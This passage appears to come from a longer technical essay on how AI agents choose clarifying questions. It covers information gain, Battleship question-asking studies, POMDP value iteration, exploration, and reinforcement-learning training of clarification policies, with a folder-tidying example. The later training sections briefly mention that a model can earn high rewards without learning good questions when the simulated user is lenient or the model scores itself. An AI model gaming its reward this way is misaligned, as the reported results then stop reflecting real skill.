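The products equal the yes-weighted scores because these invented records match the agent's probabilities exactly. Real records would only come close. Each product is also the total number of bits from yeses divided by the number of times the agent asked, so the agent needs to store only two numbers per question. The third step is necessary because a yes sometimes raises the entropy, and a probability can't be negative.

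This estimator is an illustration, and no published system appears to use it in this form. The closest published method, from *Modeling Question Asking Using Neural Program Generation* (Wang and Lake, 2019), takes both yes and no answers into account. It generates practice questions for a neural network that plays the Battleship game described earlier, sampling them so that the logarithm of a question's probability rises in proportion to its expected information gain.

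### Counting the noes as well

If the agent also records how much entropy each no removed, it can average over all the answers and so estimate the expected information gain. The table compares the resulting prior with the one from yeses alone. The last column follows Wang and Lake's approach in its simplest form, which raises e to the power of each gain and then divides by the total. (Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

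| Question | Yeses only | Expected information gain | Exponential of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| "Is it B?" | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| "Is it C?" | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| "Is it D?" | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The deletion question's share of the prior more than doubles. If the agent makes three random draws from the prior, the chance that it considers this question rises from 26 to 52 per cent. This matters most when the person will answer only two questions, because the agent should then ask about deletion first.

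Text classification, where a program has to choose which words to use to sort documents into categories, has a similar distinction. According to Zheng, Wu and Srihari, one-sided measures select only the words that best indicate a document belongs to a category, while two-sided measures, such as information gain, also select words that indicate it doesn't.

### Questions with few records

Averages over a few dialogues are unreliable. For example, "Is it C?" has a 1 in 8 chance of a yes. If the agent has asked it only twice, there is a 77 per cent chance that both answers were no, which gives the question a score of zero. There is a 1 in 64 chance that both were yes, which gives it a score of 1.75, twice that of "Is it A?"

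The agent can smooth these scores with imaginary records, as it can for the prior over meanings. It gives each imaginary record the average score of all five questions, about 0.39 bits. With eight imaginary records, "Is it C?" scores (0 + 8 × 0.39)/10 = 0.31 after two noes and (3.5 + 8 × 0.39)/10 = 0.66 after two yeses. After 80 real answers, ten of them yes, it scores 0.23, close to the unsmoothed 0.22. The choice of eight is arbitrary. A larger number makes the scores steadier, but the agent takes longer to detect real differences between questions.

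Another remedy is to pool the records of similar questions. "Should I delete anything?" and "Can I throw any files away?" distinguish between the same meanings, so the agent can count them as one question. It can also pool more loosely by smoothing each question's estimate towards the average for its kind instead of the average for all questions. A new question of the form "Is it X?" would then start from 0.44, the average of the four such questions in the table.

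If only yeses count, pooling a question with its reverse can give both the wrong score. The deletion question and its reverse, "Do you want to keep every file?", have yes-weighted scores of 0.188 and 0.624, but pooling equal numbers of records would give both a score of 0.41. Expected information gain avoids this problem.

### Where the records mislead

Recording more dialogues would not correct the deletion question's low score, because the estimator does not use the information in no answers. It would not fix three other problems either.

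The scores, like equal weights, depend on how finely the agent divides the meanings. If it lists sorting by type, by date and by project separately, each with a probability of 1/6, a yes to "Do you want the files sorted?" leaves three possibilities and removes only 0.96 of the 2.54 bits of entropy. The question's yes-weighted score falls from 0.875 to 0.48, while the score for "Is it B?" rises to 0.64 and ranks first. The sorting question still ranks first by expected information gain, with 1 bit against 0.81 for "Is it B?"

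A meaning that the agent hasn't thought of causes more trouble. Suppose some people want their files compressed or backed up, and the agent asks "Do you want something else?" A yes is valuable because it stops the agent from doing the wrong thing. But if the agent then thinks of eight new meanings that seem equally likely, its entropy rises from 1.75 to 3 bits. The product is negative, so the third step gives the question a probability of zero. Counting the noes doesn't help, because a no leaves the agent's list unchanged. The agent would therefore stop asking the one question that could reveal a gap in its list.

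The records also cover only the questions the agent asked, in the situations where it asked them. An agent that always checks the meanings from most to least likely asks "Is it B?" only after a no to "Is it A?" At that point the chance of a yes is 1/2 and a yes removes 1.5 bits, for a score of 0.75. As an opening question, "Is it B?" should score only 0.44. Keeping separate records for opening questions would fix this. But this agent never asks the deletion question, so it has no records of that question.

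### Learning how people put questions together

A developer can instead learn the prior from questions that people ask. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2017), in *Question Asking as Program Generation*, did this with the 605 questions that their 40 Battleship players typed. About 15 per cent of the questions for any one board did not appear for any other board. A prior that only reweights past questions would give these zero probability, so the model had to be able to construct new ones.

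They therefore represented the questions as small programs. "How long is the blue ship?" becomes (size Blue), and "Is the red ship longer than the blue ship?" becomes (> (size Red) (size Blue)). A grammar, a set of rules for building larger programs from smaller ones, can express all 605 questions and a vast number of others. In the folder example, "Should I delete anything?" would be a program that returns yes for C and D and no for A and B.

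The model gives each question x an *energy*, which is a weighted sum of the question's features f₁, f₂, and so on:

E(x) = θ₁f₁(x) + θ₂f₂(x) + … + θₖfₖ(x)

The probability that someone asks the question is then

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all the questions the grammar can build from up to 100 functions. Lowering a question's energy by 1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The features measure:

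- **Informativeness:** the expected information gain, plus a marker for questions that yield nothing.
- **Complexity:** how unlikely the grammar is to produce the program if it picks its rules at random. Longer programs are more complex.
- **Answer type:** whether the answer is a yes or no, a number, a colour or a location.

One more feature filters out programs such as 1 + 1, which have nothing to do with the board.

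The complexity feature is there because expected information gain alone often favours absurd questions. An example is "What is the length of the red ship, plus ten times the length of the blue ship, plus a hundred times the length of the purple ship?" The answer gives all three lengths in one number, but few people would want to work it out.

Rothe and colleagues fitted the model by searching for the weights θ that made the players' questions most probable. At each step, they compared the average of each feature in the players' questions with its average under the model, then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. For example, if the model's questions were more complex than the players', the weight on complexity went up. The fit was complete when the averages matched. There were too many possible questions to calculate the model's averages exactly, so they estimated those averages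 from a sample of 150,000 questions.

They fitted the model to 15 boards at a time and used it to predict the questions players asked about a sixteenth. The table shows results for the full model and for versions that each lack one kind of feature. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the players' questions, so values closer to zero are better. The correlation compares the model's ranking of the questions with how often players asked them.

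| Version | Log-likelihood | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −1,400 | 0.64 |
| Without informativeness | −1,465 | 0.65 |
| Without complexity | −22,993 | −0.36 |
| Without answer type | −1,419 | 0.55 |

Complexity clearly matters most, and the evidence that informativeness matters is much weaker. The log-likelihoods are approximate, and when Rothe and colleagues re-estimated them many times, the full model beat the version without informativeness in only 81 per cent of cases. The version without informativeness also predicted the question frequencies just as well, although the correlations are limited evidence because players asked many of the questions only once.

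The fitted model can also produce sensible questions that no player had asked, such as "Are all the ships horizontal?" To check that a question was new, Rothe and colleagues treated two questions as the same if they divided the possible boards the same way, or if their programs differed only in details such as which ship they named. An agent could use a similar test to decide which records to pool.

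### Human questions and informative questions

Wang and Lake replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network. They trained it first on 20,000 questions sampled according to information gain and then on the players' questions. When they skipped the second stage, the log-likelihood fell from −150 to −415, so the questions people ask must differ considerably from a distribution based on information alone.

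A version of the network without the board as input did almost as well as the full one, at −154. Questions like "How long is the red ship?" are useful on almost any board when little is known. Including the board helped more when the players already knew a lot about it (−156 with the board, −163 without). An agent can therefore probably use a fixed prior for its first question, but the prior for later questions should depend on the answers so far.

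Wang and Lake also trained the network by reinforcement learning, without any human questions. When they used information gain as the reward, the network produced only a very small set of high-scoring questions. They got more variety by giving the same reward to every question with an information gain above 0.95 bits. The best of these networks asked questions with an average information gain of 1.77 bits, compared with 0.97 for a network trained on the players' questions.

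A prior learned from people's questions also reflects the weaknesses of those questions. Rothe and colleagues found in 2018 that people judge questions better than they write them, so a developer might do better to show people several candidate questions and record which they choose.

### A language model's proposals as a prior

A language model that writes questions has an implicit prior over them, in which a question's probability is how often the model would propose it. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024) used language models in this way on the same Battleship boards. Its system samples several questions, has the model translate each into a program, calculates the expected information gain of each, and keeps the question with the highest. The table shows the quality of single proposals, before selection. The language models were given examples of people's questions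 about other boards.

| Source of the question | Average gain in bits | Informative questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.27 | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 59% |
| CodeLlama | 0.65 | 45% |
| Random programs from the grammar | 0.36 | 38% |

Some of the models' questions count as uninformative only because the translation failed, but many asked for something the board already showed. Giving GPT-4 a picture of the board did not help. Choosing the most informative of several proposals made up for much of this. The best of five was about as informative as the average human question, and the best of ten was better, but even the best of 50 fell short of the best human questions.

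The prompt also changes the prior. When the prompt had no examples from people, GPT-4 mostly asked about single squares in Battleship, such as "Is there a ship at 2C?", which is like asking about one meaning at a time.

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested newer models on full games with yes/no questions. 18.5 per cent of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6 per cent of GPT-4o's could not yield any information. Choosing the best of up to ten proposals reduced these shares to 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. GPT-5 rarely asked such questions, and choosing among proposals did not significantly improve its play.

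Stronger models still leave out many questions when they clarify requests. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 programming tasks with missing details and compared their questions with a list of those that needed asking. Under a simple prompt to ask a question or write the code, 59 per cent of GPT-5.5's questions were on the list, but it asked only 15 per cent of the listed questions. The models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made them ask fewer questions.

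When Fang and colleagues had the models search for more questions over several rounds, the models found most of the listed ones within about four. So the models could produce the right questions, but their implicit priors gave these questions a low probability. The extra rounds also produced many needless questions, so the system discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers and writes three programs for each answer. It keeps the question only if the two sets of programs behave differently on the same inputs.

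With a limit of five questions per task, models using this method asked 38 per cent of the listed questions on average, up from 19 per cent. The share of their questions that were on the list also rose, from 42 to 45 per cent, so the gain did not come only from asking more questions. An agent tidying a folder could run a similar check by working out what it would do to the files after a yes and after a no.

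### Proposing freely or from a list of meanings

A model can propose questions from the dialogue alone, or it can first see a list of sampled meanings and propose questions that divide it. Choudhury and colleagues tried both. Showing the list worked well in guessing games, where the possible targets are distinct, but less well for people's tastes in films, which are complex and overlap. The model may also write questions that fit the sampled meanings too closely, which is a serious risk when the sample contains only a few obvious ones. The agent of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues takes an approach between these two, giving the model a summary of the agent's current beliefs. The model proposes several questions, and the agent keeps the one with the highest estimated net value.

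In the folder example, a model given the four meanings could easily generate "Should I delete anything?", since two of them involve deletion. It is less likely to generate "Should I compress anything?", because none of them involves compression. A model that generates questions freely might produce the second question, but the agent would discard it because the answer is no under all four meanings, so its expected information gain is zero.

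Free proposals can therefore fill gaps in the list only if the agent treats them as hints about what it has missed. If it adds compression to the list and gives it a probability of 5 per cent, asking about compression yields an expected 0.29 bits. That is too little to make it the opening question, but the agent can still ask it later in the dialogue.

Sampling and scoring questions also produces training examples that can improve the implicit prior. *CLAIM* has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated reply to each candidate question, then saves the question that most reduces the entropy of their answers. A model trained on enough of these examples should propose good questions more often, so the agent would need to sample and score fewer of them.

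## How an approximate first policy improves towards the optimal one

An agent starts with a rough questioning policy if it has only a few records or relies on whatever questions a language model proposes. How much it can improve depends on what is wrong with that policy and what the best possible policy would do instead.

### The optimal policy

Let b be the agent's belief, which is the probability it currently gives each meaning. Let V(b) be the value of that belief: how well things turn out on average if the agent makes the best choice at every step from here on. The agent can act or ask another question, so V(b) is the larger of two numbers:

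- **Acting now:** the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ b(m) × u(a, m)
- **Asking first:** the highest value, over all questions q, of P(yes) × V(b after a yes) + P(no) × V(b after a no) − c(q)

Here u(a, m) is how good action a is for a person who meant m, and c(q) is the burden of answering question q. The optimal policy takes whichever option gives the larger number. V appears on both sides because the value of a question depends on what the agent does with the answer.

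Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, modeled the task of finding out what a person wants as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. Here the hidden state is what the person wants. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain that the agent needs to remember only its belief about the hidden state, because earlier questions and answers add no further information if the agent has computed that belief correctly.

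For the folder, suppose the right action is worth 1, a wrong action is worth 0 and each question subtracts 0.1. A wrong deletion is much worse than a wrong subfolder, but giving both the same value keeps the arithmetic short. The agent can find the optimal policy by value iteration. It first works out the value of acting immediately, uses that to work out the best policy with one question, and so on.

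| Questions allowed | Best first move | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sort the files | 0.5 |
| 1 | "Is it A?" (tied with "Is it B?") | 0.65 |
| 2 | "Should I delete anything?" | 0.8 |
| 3 or more | "Is it A?" | 0.825 |

The best first question changes twice as the agent looks further ahead. With one question, the agent can act correctly for at most two of the meanings, so its chance of acting correctly is at most 3/4, the total probability of the two most likely meanings. With two questions, it can always identify the meaning by asking about deletion first. With three, it can ask about the meanings one at a time, starting with the most likely, which takes 1.75 questions on average. Allowing a fourth question doesn't improve on this, so this policy is optimal.

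This calculation is easy because the answers are reliable. The agent's belief depends only on which meanings remain, so only 15 beliefs can arise. If people sometimes answer wrongly, no answer rules a meaning out completely, and nearly every new combination of answers produces a new belief. According to *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard in the number of hidden states, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, concludes that exact methods are practical only for very simple problems.

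The recursion is even harder to apply to an open-ended dialogue, because it requires a complete list of meanings, a complete list of questions and the probability of each answer, and an agent talking to a real person has none of these. Even with unlimited computing power, the agent could find only the policy that is optimal for its own model of the person.

### What more data can and cannot correct

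A first policy may have the wrong prior over meanings, be short-sighted, or rest on a wrong model of how people answer. Updating on records of what people wanted corrects the prior fairly quickly.

They do not correct short-sightedness. In the earlier example with weights of 15, 7, 6, 6 and 5, the greedy policy had exactly the right probabilities and still asked more questions than necessary. Boutilier points out a more serious case, in which no single question could change the agent's decision. An agent that looks only one question ahead will then never ask anything, even when two questions together would determine the right decision.

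Suppose the agent finds a large archive in the folder. It should delete the archive only if the person no longer needs it and also has a copy elsewhere. The two conditions are independent and each has probability 1/2, so keeping the archive is right with probability 3/4. If the agent asks about one condition and learns that it is false, keeping the archive is certainly right. If the condition is true, keeping and deleting are equally likely to be right. The agent's chance of acting correctly after one question is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as before. If the agent also asks about the second condition whenever the first is true, it asks 1.5 questions on average and is always right.

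An agent that scores questions by expected information gain would avoid this mistake, because the first question removes an average of 0.31 bits of uncertainty about whether to delete. But it can still miss a question whose main benefit is to make later questions useful. To correct this, the agent has to plan further ahead or learn from how complete dialogues turned out.

To correct a wrong model of how people answer, the agent needs a different kind of record. Suppose 70 per cent of people who want duplicates removed say no to "Should I delete anything?", because they don't think of removing a spare copy as deleting, but the agent assumes that only 5 per cent will say no. To find the mistake, it has to store each answer together with the meaning that the person later confirmed, because counting how many people wanted duplicates removed won't reveal it. Even these records won't help if the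 model can't be adjusted to fit them, for instance because it treats every answer as certain.

### When one dialogue settles on the right meaning

Within a single dialogue, Bayes' rule shows when the agent's belief moves towards the truth. Let m* be the true meaning and m a rival. The odds are the probability of m* divided by the probability of m, and after several answers

log₂(new odds) = log₂(old odds) + Σ log₂[P(answer if m*) / P(answer if m)]

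with one term in the sum for each answer. (This assumes that, for a person with a given meaning, one answer does not affect the next.) If the agent predicts answers correctly, the average term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that the two meanings produce. It is never negative, and it is zero only when both meanings lead to the same answers equally often. So if the agent keeps asking questions that distinguish the true meaning from every rival, the odds in its favour grow without limit.

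How fast the odds grow depends on the questions. In the earlier example, people who want something deleted say yes to the deletion question 95 per cent of the time, and the others 5 per cent. If the person wants duplicates removed, an answer to this question shifts the odds towards removing duplicates over sorting by an average of 3.8 bits. An answer to "Do you have trouble finding files?", where the probabilities of a yes are 40 and 60 per cent, shifts them by only 0.12 bits. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes 6.6 bits, or about two answers as informative as the first or 57 as informative as the second. The answers would have to come from different questions, because a person who hears the same question twice will usually repeat the answer.

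The posterior does not settle on the true meaning if:

- **Its prior probability was zero.** Multiplying zero by anything leaves zero, so no answer can bring the meaning back.
- **The questions do not separate it from a rival.** People who want duplicates removed and people who want old files deleted answer the deletion question in the same way, so it never changes the odds between those two meanings.
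- **The agent's model of the answers is too far off.** The posterior then moves towards whichever meaning best predicts the actual answers, and this may be the wrong one.

An agent with a wrong model of how people answer can be misled by their answers. For example, some people who want duplicates removed don't think of this as deleting. If 70 per cent of them say no to a question about deleting, and the agent expects only 5 per cent to, each answer shifts the odds by an average of 1.7 bits towards sorting, the wrong task. More questions like this would make the agent more confident in the wrong task. Once the agent has learned the true figure from records, the same question shifts the odds by an average of 0.47 bits towards removing duplicates, which is much less than it had expected but still useful.

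These results are about long dialogues. The agent may still be unsure after a person answers three questions, even when all the conditions hold, so most of the improvement has to come from dialogues with other people.

### Learning from one dialogue to the next

After each dialogue, the agent can record the request, the questions, the answers and the meaning the person confirmed. It then re-estimates the prior over meanings and the probability of each answer, and uses these estimates to re-rank the questions for the next dialogue.

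It is possible to calculate how quickly this corrects the prior. As explained earlier, an agent that believes q when the truth is p pays an average price of D(p‖q) bits. Suppose the agent has recorded N cases and uses the observed shares as its prior, so that q differs from p by a small error dᵢ for each meaning i. The errors add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm in D(p‖q) for small errors gives

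D(p‖q) ≈ 1/(2 ln 2) × Σ dᵢ²/pᵢ

The share of N independent cases that fall under meaning i has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N, which is the average of dᵢ². Each term of the sum therefore averages (1 − pᵢ)/N. With four meanings, the terms add up to (4 − 1)/N, because the probabilities themselves sum to 1. So

expected excess ≈ 3/(2N ln 2) bits

The excess is about 0.02 bits after 100 cases and 0.002 after 1,000. The formula doesn't contain the true probabilities, so the result is the same whether one meaning dominates or all four are equally likely. With n meanings, the 3 becomes n − 1, so an agent choosing between 20 meanings would have an excess of about 0.14 bits after 100 cases.

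The derivation assumes that the list of meanings is complete, that each record shows what the person really wanted, and that future users resemble past ones. If people's wishes drift over time, old records will eventually do more harm than good. N must also be large enough for every meaning to have turned up several times. Without smoothing, the average excess is technically infinite, because a meaning may never appear in the records and so get an estimated probability of zero. For a meaning with a true probability of 1/8, the chance of this is about 1.6 in a million after 100 cases. Adding one imaginary case for each meaning removes the problem.

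The excess in bits can also overstate the number of extra questions. In the folder example, small errors in the prior add questions only if they change the order in which the agent asks them. After 100 cases, there is roughly a 4 per cent chance that one kind of deletion will look more common than renaming. Asking in that order adds an eighth of a question, so the average increase is about 0.005 questions per dialogue.

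### Why the agent has to try questions it thinks are worse

The calculation works because each person reveals the true meaning no matter which question the agent asks. But the agent can record how well a question works only when it asks that question.

Suppose people will answer only two questions. An agent that opens with "Is it A?" takes the right action in 87.5 per cent of dialogues, because it sometimes has to guess between the two kinds of deletion. Opening with "Should I delete anything?" would always succeed if people answered perfectly, but suppose misunderstandings lower its success rate to 95 per cent. The agent tries each opening once and, by bad luck, "Should I delete anything?" fails and "Is it A?" succeeds.

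If the agent always uses the opening with the better record, it will never open with the deletion question again, so that question's record will stay at zero out of one. The success rate for "Is it A?" will settle near 87.5 per cent. Even after a million dialogues, the agent will still fail 7.5 more times per hundred than it needs to.

Random exploration prevents this. Suppose the agent picks one of its five openings at random in one dialogue out of 20. Each opening then gets, on average, at least one trial per 100 dialogues. If the next eight trials of the deletion question succeed, which takes about 800 dialogues, its record rises to eight out of nine, or 89 per cent, and it overtakes "Is it A?". The agent can explore less often as its records grow, but if it stops too early, an unlucky start can become permanent.

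*Thompson sampling* wastes fewer trials. For each opening, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates instead of a single estimate. Before each dialogue, it draws a random value from each distribution and uses the opening with the highest draw. An opening with few trials is sometimes chosen because its distribution is wide, while one that has failed many times almost never is.

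If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, then after one failure the value drawn for the deletion question has a 1.6 per cent chance of exceeding 87.5 per cent, so the agent at first retries the question about once in 64 dialogues. After one success the chance rises to 4.3 per cent, and after eight to 36 per cent. If we assume that the agent already knows the success rate of "Is it A?" well, and ignore the other openings, it would collect the eight successes in about 125 dialogues instead of 800.

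Exploration can also fill gaps in the agent's knowledge of how people answer. *Learning-to-Ask*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes a program that plays twenty questions using a table that records answers to questions about people and characters. In the larger of their two tables, with 10,440 entries and 1,819 questions, 96 per cent of the cells were empty. Once the program has guessed who the player has in mind, it can fill in empty cells by asking more questions, choosing ones the player can probably answer.

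The program also learned which questions to ask by trial and error, with a reward for winning the game. It won 62 per cent of simulated games on the large table, compared with 29 per cent for a policy based on entropy. On a smaller table with fewer missing entries, it won 85 per cent, compared with 52 per cent. Because the reward depended on the whole game, the program could learn to ask questions that help only later. But it could also learn to work around the missing entries, so the results don't show how much of its advantage came from looking ahead.

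### Searching old answers for good interviews

Trying poor questions on real people uses up their patience. A developer can do much of the exploring beforehand by training the agent on recorded or simulated dialogues. The essayist Gwern proposes one way to do this in *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*. The aim is a language model that can find out what someone is like from as few questions as possible:

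1. Train the model on a large set of answered questionnaires, with each answer labelled by question and respondent. The model learns to predict who gave a set of answers.
2. For each respondent, search for the question whose answer most increases the probability of that respondent. Then search the remaining questions for the next best one, and stop when the model can easily tell who it is.
3. Train the model on the resulting sequences as examples of good interviews.
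4. Use it to interview new people, add their answers to the records, and repeat.

The respondent's identity plays the same role here as the meaning does in the folder example. The data should ideally link each person's answers across many tests. Data from a few people who took every test would be more useful than data from thousands who took one each.

So far the model can only ask questions from existing questionnaires. To get beyond them, Gwern suggests simulating perhaps 10,000 people. The model makes up an interview, treats it as the record of a new respondent, and predicts how this person would answer any other question. Developers could ask these simulated people a huge number of new questions and search the answers in the same way. If every question in the training data is new, the model can't succeed by memorising a questionnaire.

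The search has a weakness because it chooses each question when the answer is already known. In the folder example, it would pick "Is it C?" as the best first question for a person who wanted duplicates removed. That question raises the probability of the true meaning from 1/8 to 1, whereas the deletion question raises it only to 1/2. Similarly, the search would pick "Is it A?" for everyone who wanted sorting and "Is it B?" for everyone who wanted renaming.

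A model trained on these examples would choose its first question according to the prior over meanings. It would ask "Is it A?" half the time, "Is it B?" a quarter of the time, and each of the other two questions an eighth of the time. Its first question would yield 0.84 bits on average, instead of the possible 1 bit. With 16 equally likely meanings, that question would yield only 0.34 bits, because the model would ask about one meaning at random instead of splitting the list in half.

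The problem should be milder for personality tests, which don't include questions like "Are you respondent 17?" A simple remedy is for the search to choose the question that works best on average for all the respondents who gave the same answers so far, which is what expected information gain measures. Gwern's essay is a proposal without experiments, but several trained systems select their examples in a similar way.

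### Training on the best simulated dialogues

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It combined everyday requests with invented personas to make 25,500 cases. For each case, GPT-4 wrote an ideal response with access to the persona. A smaller model, Mistral 7B, was given only the request and questioned another model that played the persona. It generated ten of these dialogues for each training case, each with up to three questions. The researchers kept the dialogue from each case that made the ideal response most probable, trained Mistral 7B on these dialogues, and repeated the process.

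After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. The model also had to practise responding, because training it only on questions made it worse at answering requests. When the researchers replaced the persona's answers with those of a different persona, the ideal response still became more probable with each round, but by less. This suggests that part of the improvement came from information useful for almost anyone.

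Choosing the best of ten dialogues for a known persona favours lucky questions, just as Gwern's search does. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) partly corrects for this. Its assistant can answer directly, answer under several interpretations, or ask a question first. The assistant's prompt states a penalty for each question and for each word of the answer, and its reward is the accuracy of the result minus these penalties.

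For every query in the training set, two copies of the language model Gemma 2 9B, one playing the user, produced 192 dialogues with varying costs. The researchers found which type of response had the highest average reward over all the interpretations of the query, then trained the assistant on the best dialogue of that type for each interpretation. A lucky dialogue can therefore still influence how the assistant words a question, but the averaging makes it much less likely to influence whether the assistant asks one.

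The table shows the average reward on ambiguous queries after three rounds. AmbigQA has general knowledge questions, and PACIFIC has questions about financial documents.

| Policy | AmbigQA | PACIFIC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model told the costs | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Same, reasoning before it responds | −20.1 | 33.0 |
| Always answer directly | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always ask, then answer | −9.6 | 45.5 |
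| Trained assistant | 6.6 | 54.3 |
| Best type of response, chosen in hindsight | 15.8 | 65.2 |

The untrained model did worse than a fixed rule of always answering directly, mainly because it ignored the penalties. The trained assistant asked fewer questions when the penalty for asking was higher, including at penalties not used in training. However, it could ask at most one question per dialogue, so the experiment did not test the order of questions.

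*CLAIM* is also limited to a single question. It picks its training examples by how much a simulated reply reduces the entropy of several models' answers. It compares three candidate questions but simulates only one reply to each, so a question can be picked because that reply was unusually informative.

Even so, choosing questions by entropy helped. After training on about 10,000 of these examples, an 8-billion-parameter model asked about the right kind of missing information in 55 per cent of cases on one benchmark, compared with 43 per cent without the selection step. A second training stage used reinforcement learning, but it rewarded the model for matching the choices in the synthetic examples. Perfect training would therefore reproduce the best of three candidates, which may be far from the best possible question.

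### Rewarding informative questions

Reinforcement learning on the results of questions can avoid the problem of hindsight. If many people in the training data make the same request but want different things, "Is it C?" does well with the few who want duplicates removed and badly with everyone else, and its average reward reflects both.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters to help customer service agents in this way. After each of the agent's actions, the model decides whether to ask the user a question. Its reward for asking is how much the answer raises the log probability it assigns to the user's true goal, divided by the length of the goal's description. Asking nothing earns zero, so a question that only adds distracting text can earn less than no question.

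The simulated user had to be strict, because if it revealed the goal in response to vague questions, the helper could earn high rewards without learning to ask good ones. Training used 500 dialogues about retail orders. The tests used 115 other retail tasks and 50 tasks about airlines, which training had not covered.

The success rate, averaged over five agents, rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent. The helper asked 1.2 questions per task, and total steps rose by only 0.3. The table compares versions of the helper, each paired with the same agent, Qwen3-8B.

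| Helper | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to please a language model judging its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the probability of the goal after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent knows the full goal | 18.0% | 0 |

The helper did nearly as well as an agent that knew the full goal from the start. But that agent scored only 18 per cent, so most of the failures were not caused by missing information. The gains are also small in absolute terms. On the airline tasks, the average improvement of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three extra tasks per agent.

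The table shows a puzzling five-point gap between training with information gain and training with only the log probability of the goal after the answer. Information gain is that log probability minus the log probability before the answer. The training method compares several candidate questions for the same situation, so the earlier probability is the same for all of them, and subtracting it should not change which candidates the method favours. The gap may be partly due to chance or to some detail of the implementation.

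Because the reward scores one question at a time, even perfect training would produce a greedy policy. Pranav M R and colleagues instead reward their assistant for the share of hidden details it has recovered by the end of the dialogue. The value of the whole dialogue is the sum of what each question added, so a question that only leads to a better one still gets credit. This addresses short-sightedness directly, but the reward indicates less precisely which question helped.

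Training also has an exploration problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out that a reward for informative questions has no effect if the model never asks any. After initial training on example dialogues, their model asked no questions in testing. They therefore added a bonus for asking when the request was ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it was clear or for staying silent when it was ambiguous.

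With the information reward alone, the model asked clarifying questions about 17 per cent of the ambiguous requests in PACIFIC. Adding the bonus and penalties raised this to 87 per cent. The model also asked needlessly about 26 per cent of clear requests, up from 4 per cent, but its answers became more accurate overall. To apply the bonus, someone must first label which requests are ambiguous.

The same experiment shows a risk in letting a model score its own questions. When Li and colleagues measured information gain with a fixed copy of the original model, the final answers scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.607 when they used the model being trained, whose judgements changed as it learned. Self-scoring doesn't always cause trouble, since Deng and colleagues used it and saw the model's reward rise steadily. Each result in the PACIFIC experiment also comes from a single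 training run.

### Improvement without convergence

For a small problem with known probabilities, Kaelbling and colleagues give a bound on how far value iteration's current policy can be from the optimal one, based on how much the values changed in the last round. None of the trained systems has such a bound. Their results show improvement over a starting point but don't prove that the systems approach an optimum.

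In Berant and colleagues' experiments, performance on AmbigQA was still rising after the third round, but on PACIFIC it fell slightly. The assistant remained 9 to 11 points below a policy that chose the best type of response in hindsight. That policy is not the true optimum either, because it uses the same model's questions and answers. In *CLAIM*, the reinforcement learning stage slightly improved the choice of questions on two benchmarks, but on a third the share of questions about the right kind of missing information fell from 72 to 63 per cent.

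Pranav M R and colleagues tested whether training could teach an assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. They trained one version with impatient simulated users, who might stop answering at any moment, and another with patient users. Training with impatient users should reward this ordering, but when both versions were tested with impatient users, the version trained with them recovered 65.9 per cent of the hidden details, compared with 69.1 per cent for the version trained with patient users.

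When their assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when it had to ask one question for each hidden detail. The researchers call their work a first step and "almost surely not the global optimum".

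## When the most informative question is not the most useful

Expected information gain counts every bit of uncertainty equally, even when removing it would not change what the agent does. *Value of information* measures how much an answer is expected to improve the result of the agent's action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's 1966 article *Information Value Theory*.

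Let V be the expected reward of the best action under the agent's current probabilities. After an answer, the probabilities change, and so may the best action and its expected reward. The value of a yes/no question is

value of information = P(yes) × V(after a yes) + P(no) × V(after a no) − V(now)

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes this measure from the most that someone should pay for the answer. The two can differ for people who dislike risk. They are equal in the folder example because the burden of a question is subtracted directly from the reward.

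### Putting a price on mistakes

Suppose the right action has a reward of 1, and a wrong but harmless one, such as sorting files that the person wanted renamed, has a reward of 0. An unwanted deletion has a reward of −10, and this includes deleting duplicates when the person wanted only old files deleted. Without asking anything, the agent's best action is to sort the files, which has an expected reward of 0.5. Deleting duplicates has an expected reward of 1/8 × 1 − 7/8 × 10, or about −8.6.

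The table shows what each question is worth if the agent has to act straight after the answer.

| Question | Expected information gain | Expected reward after the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
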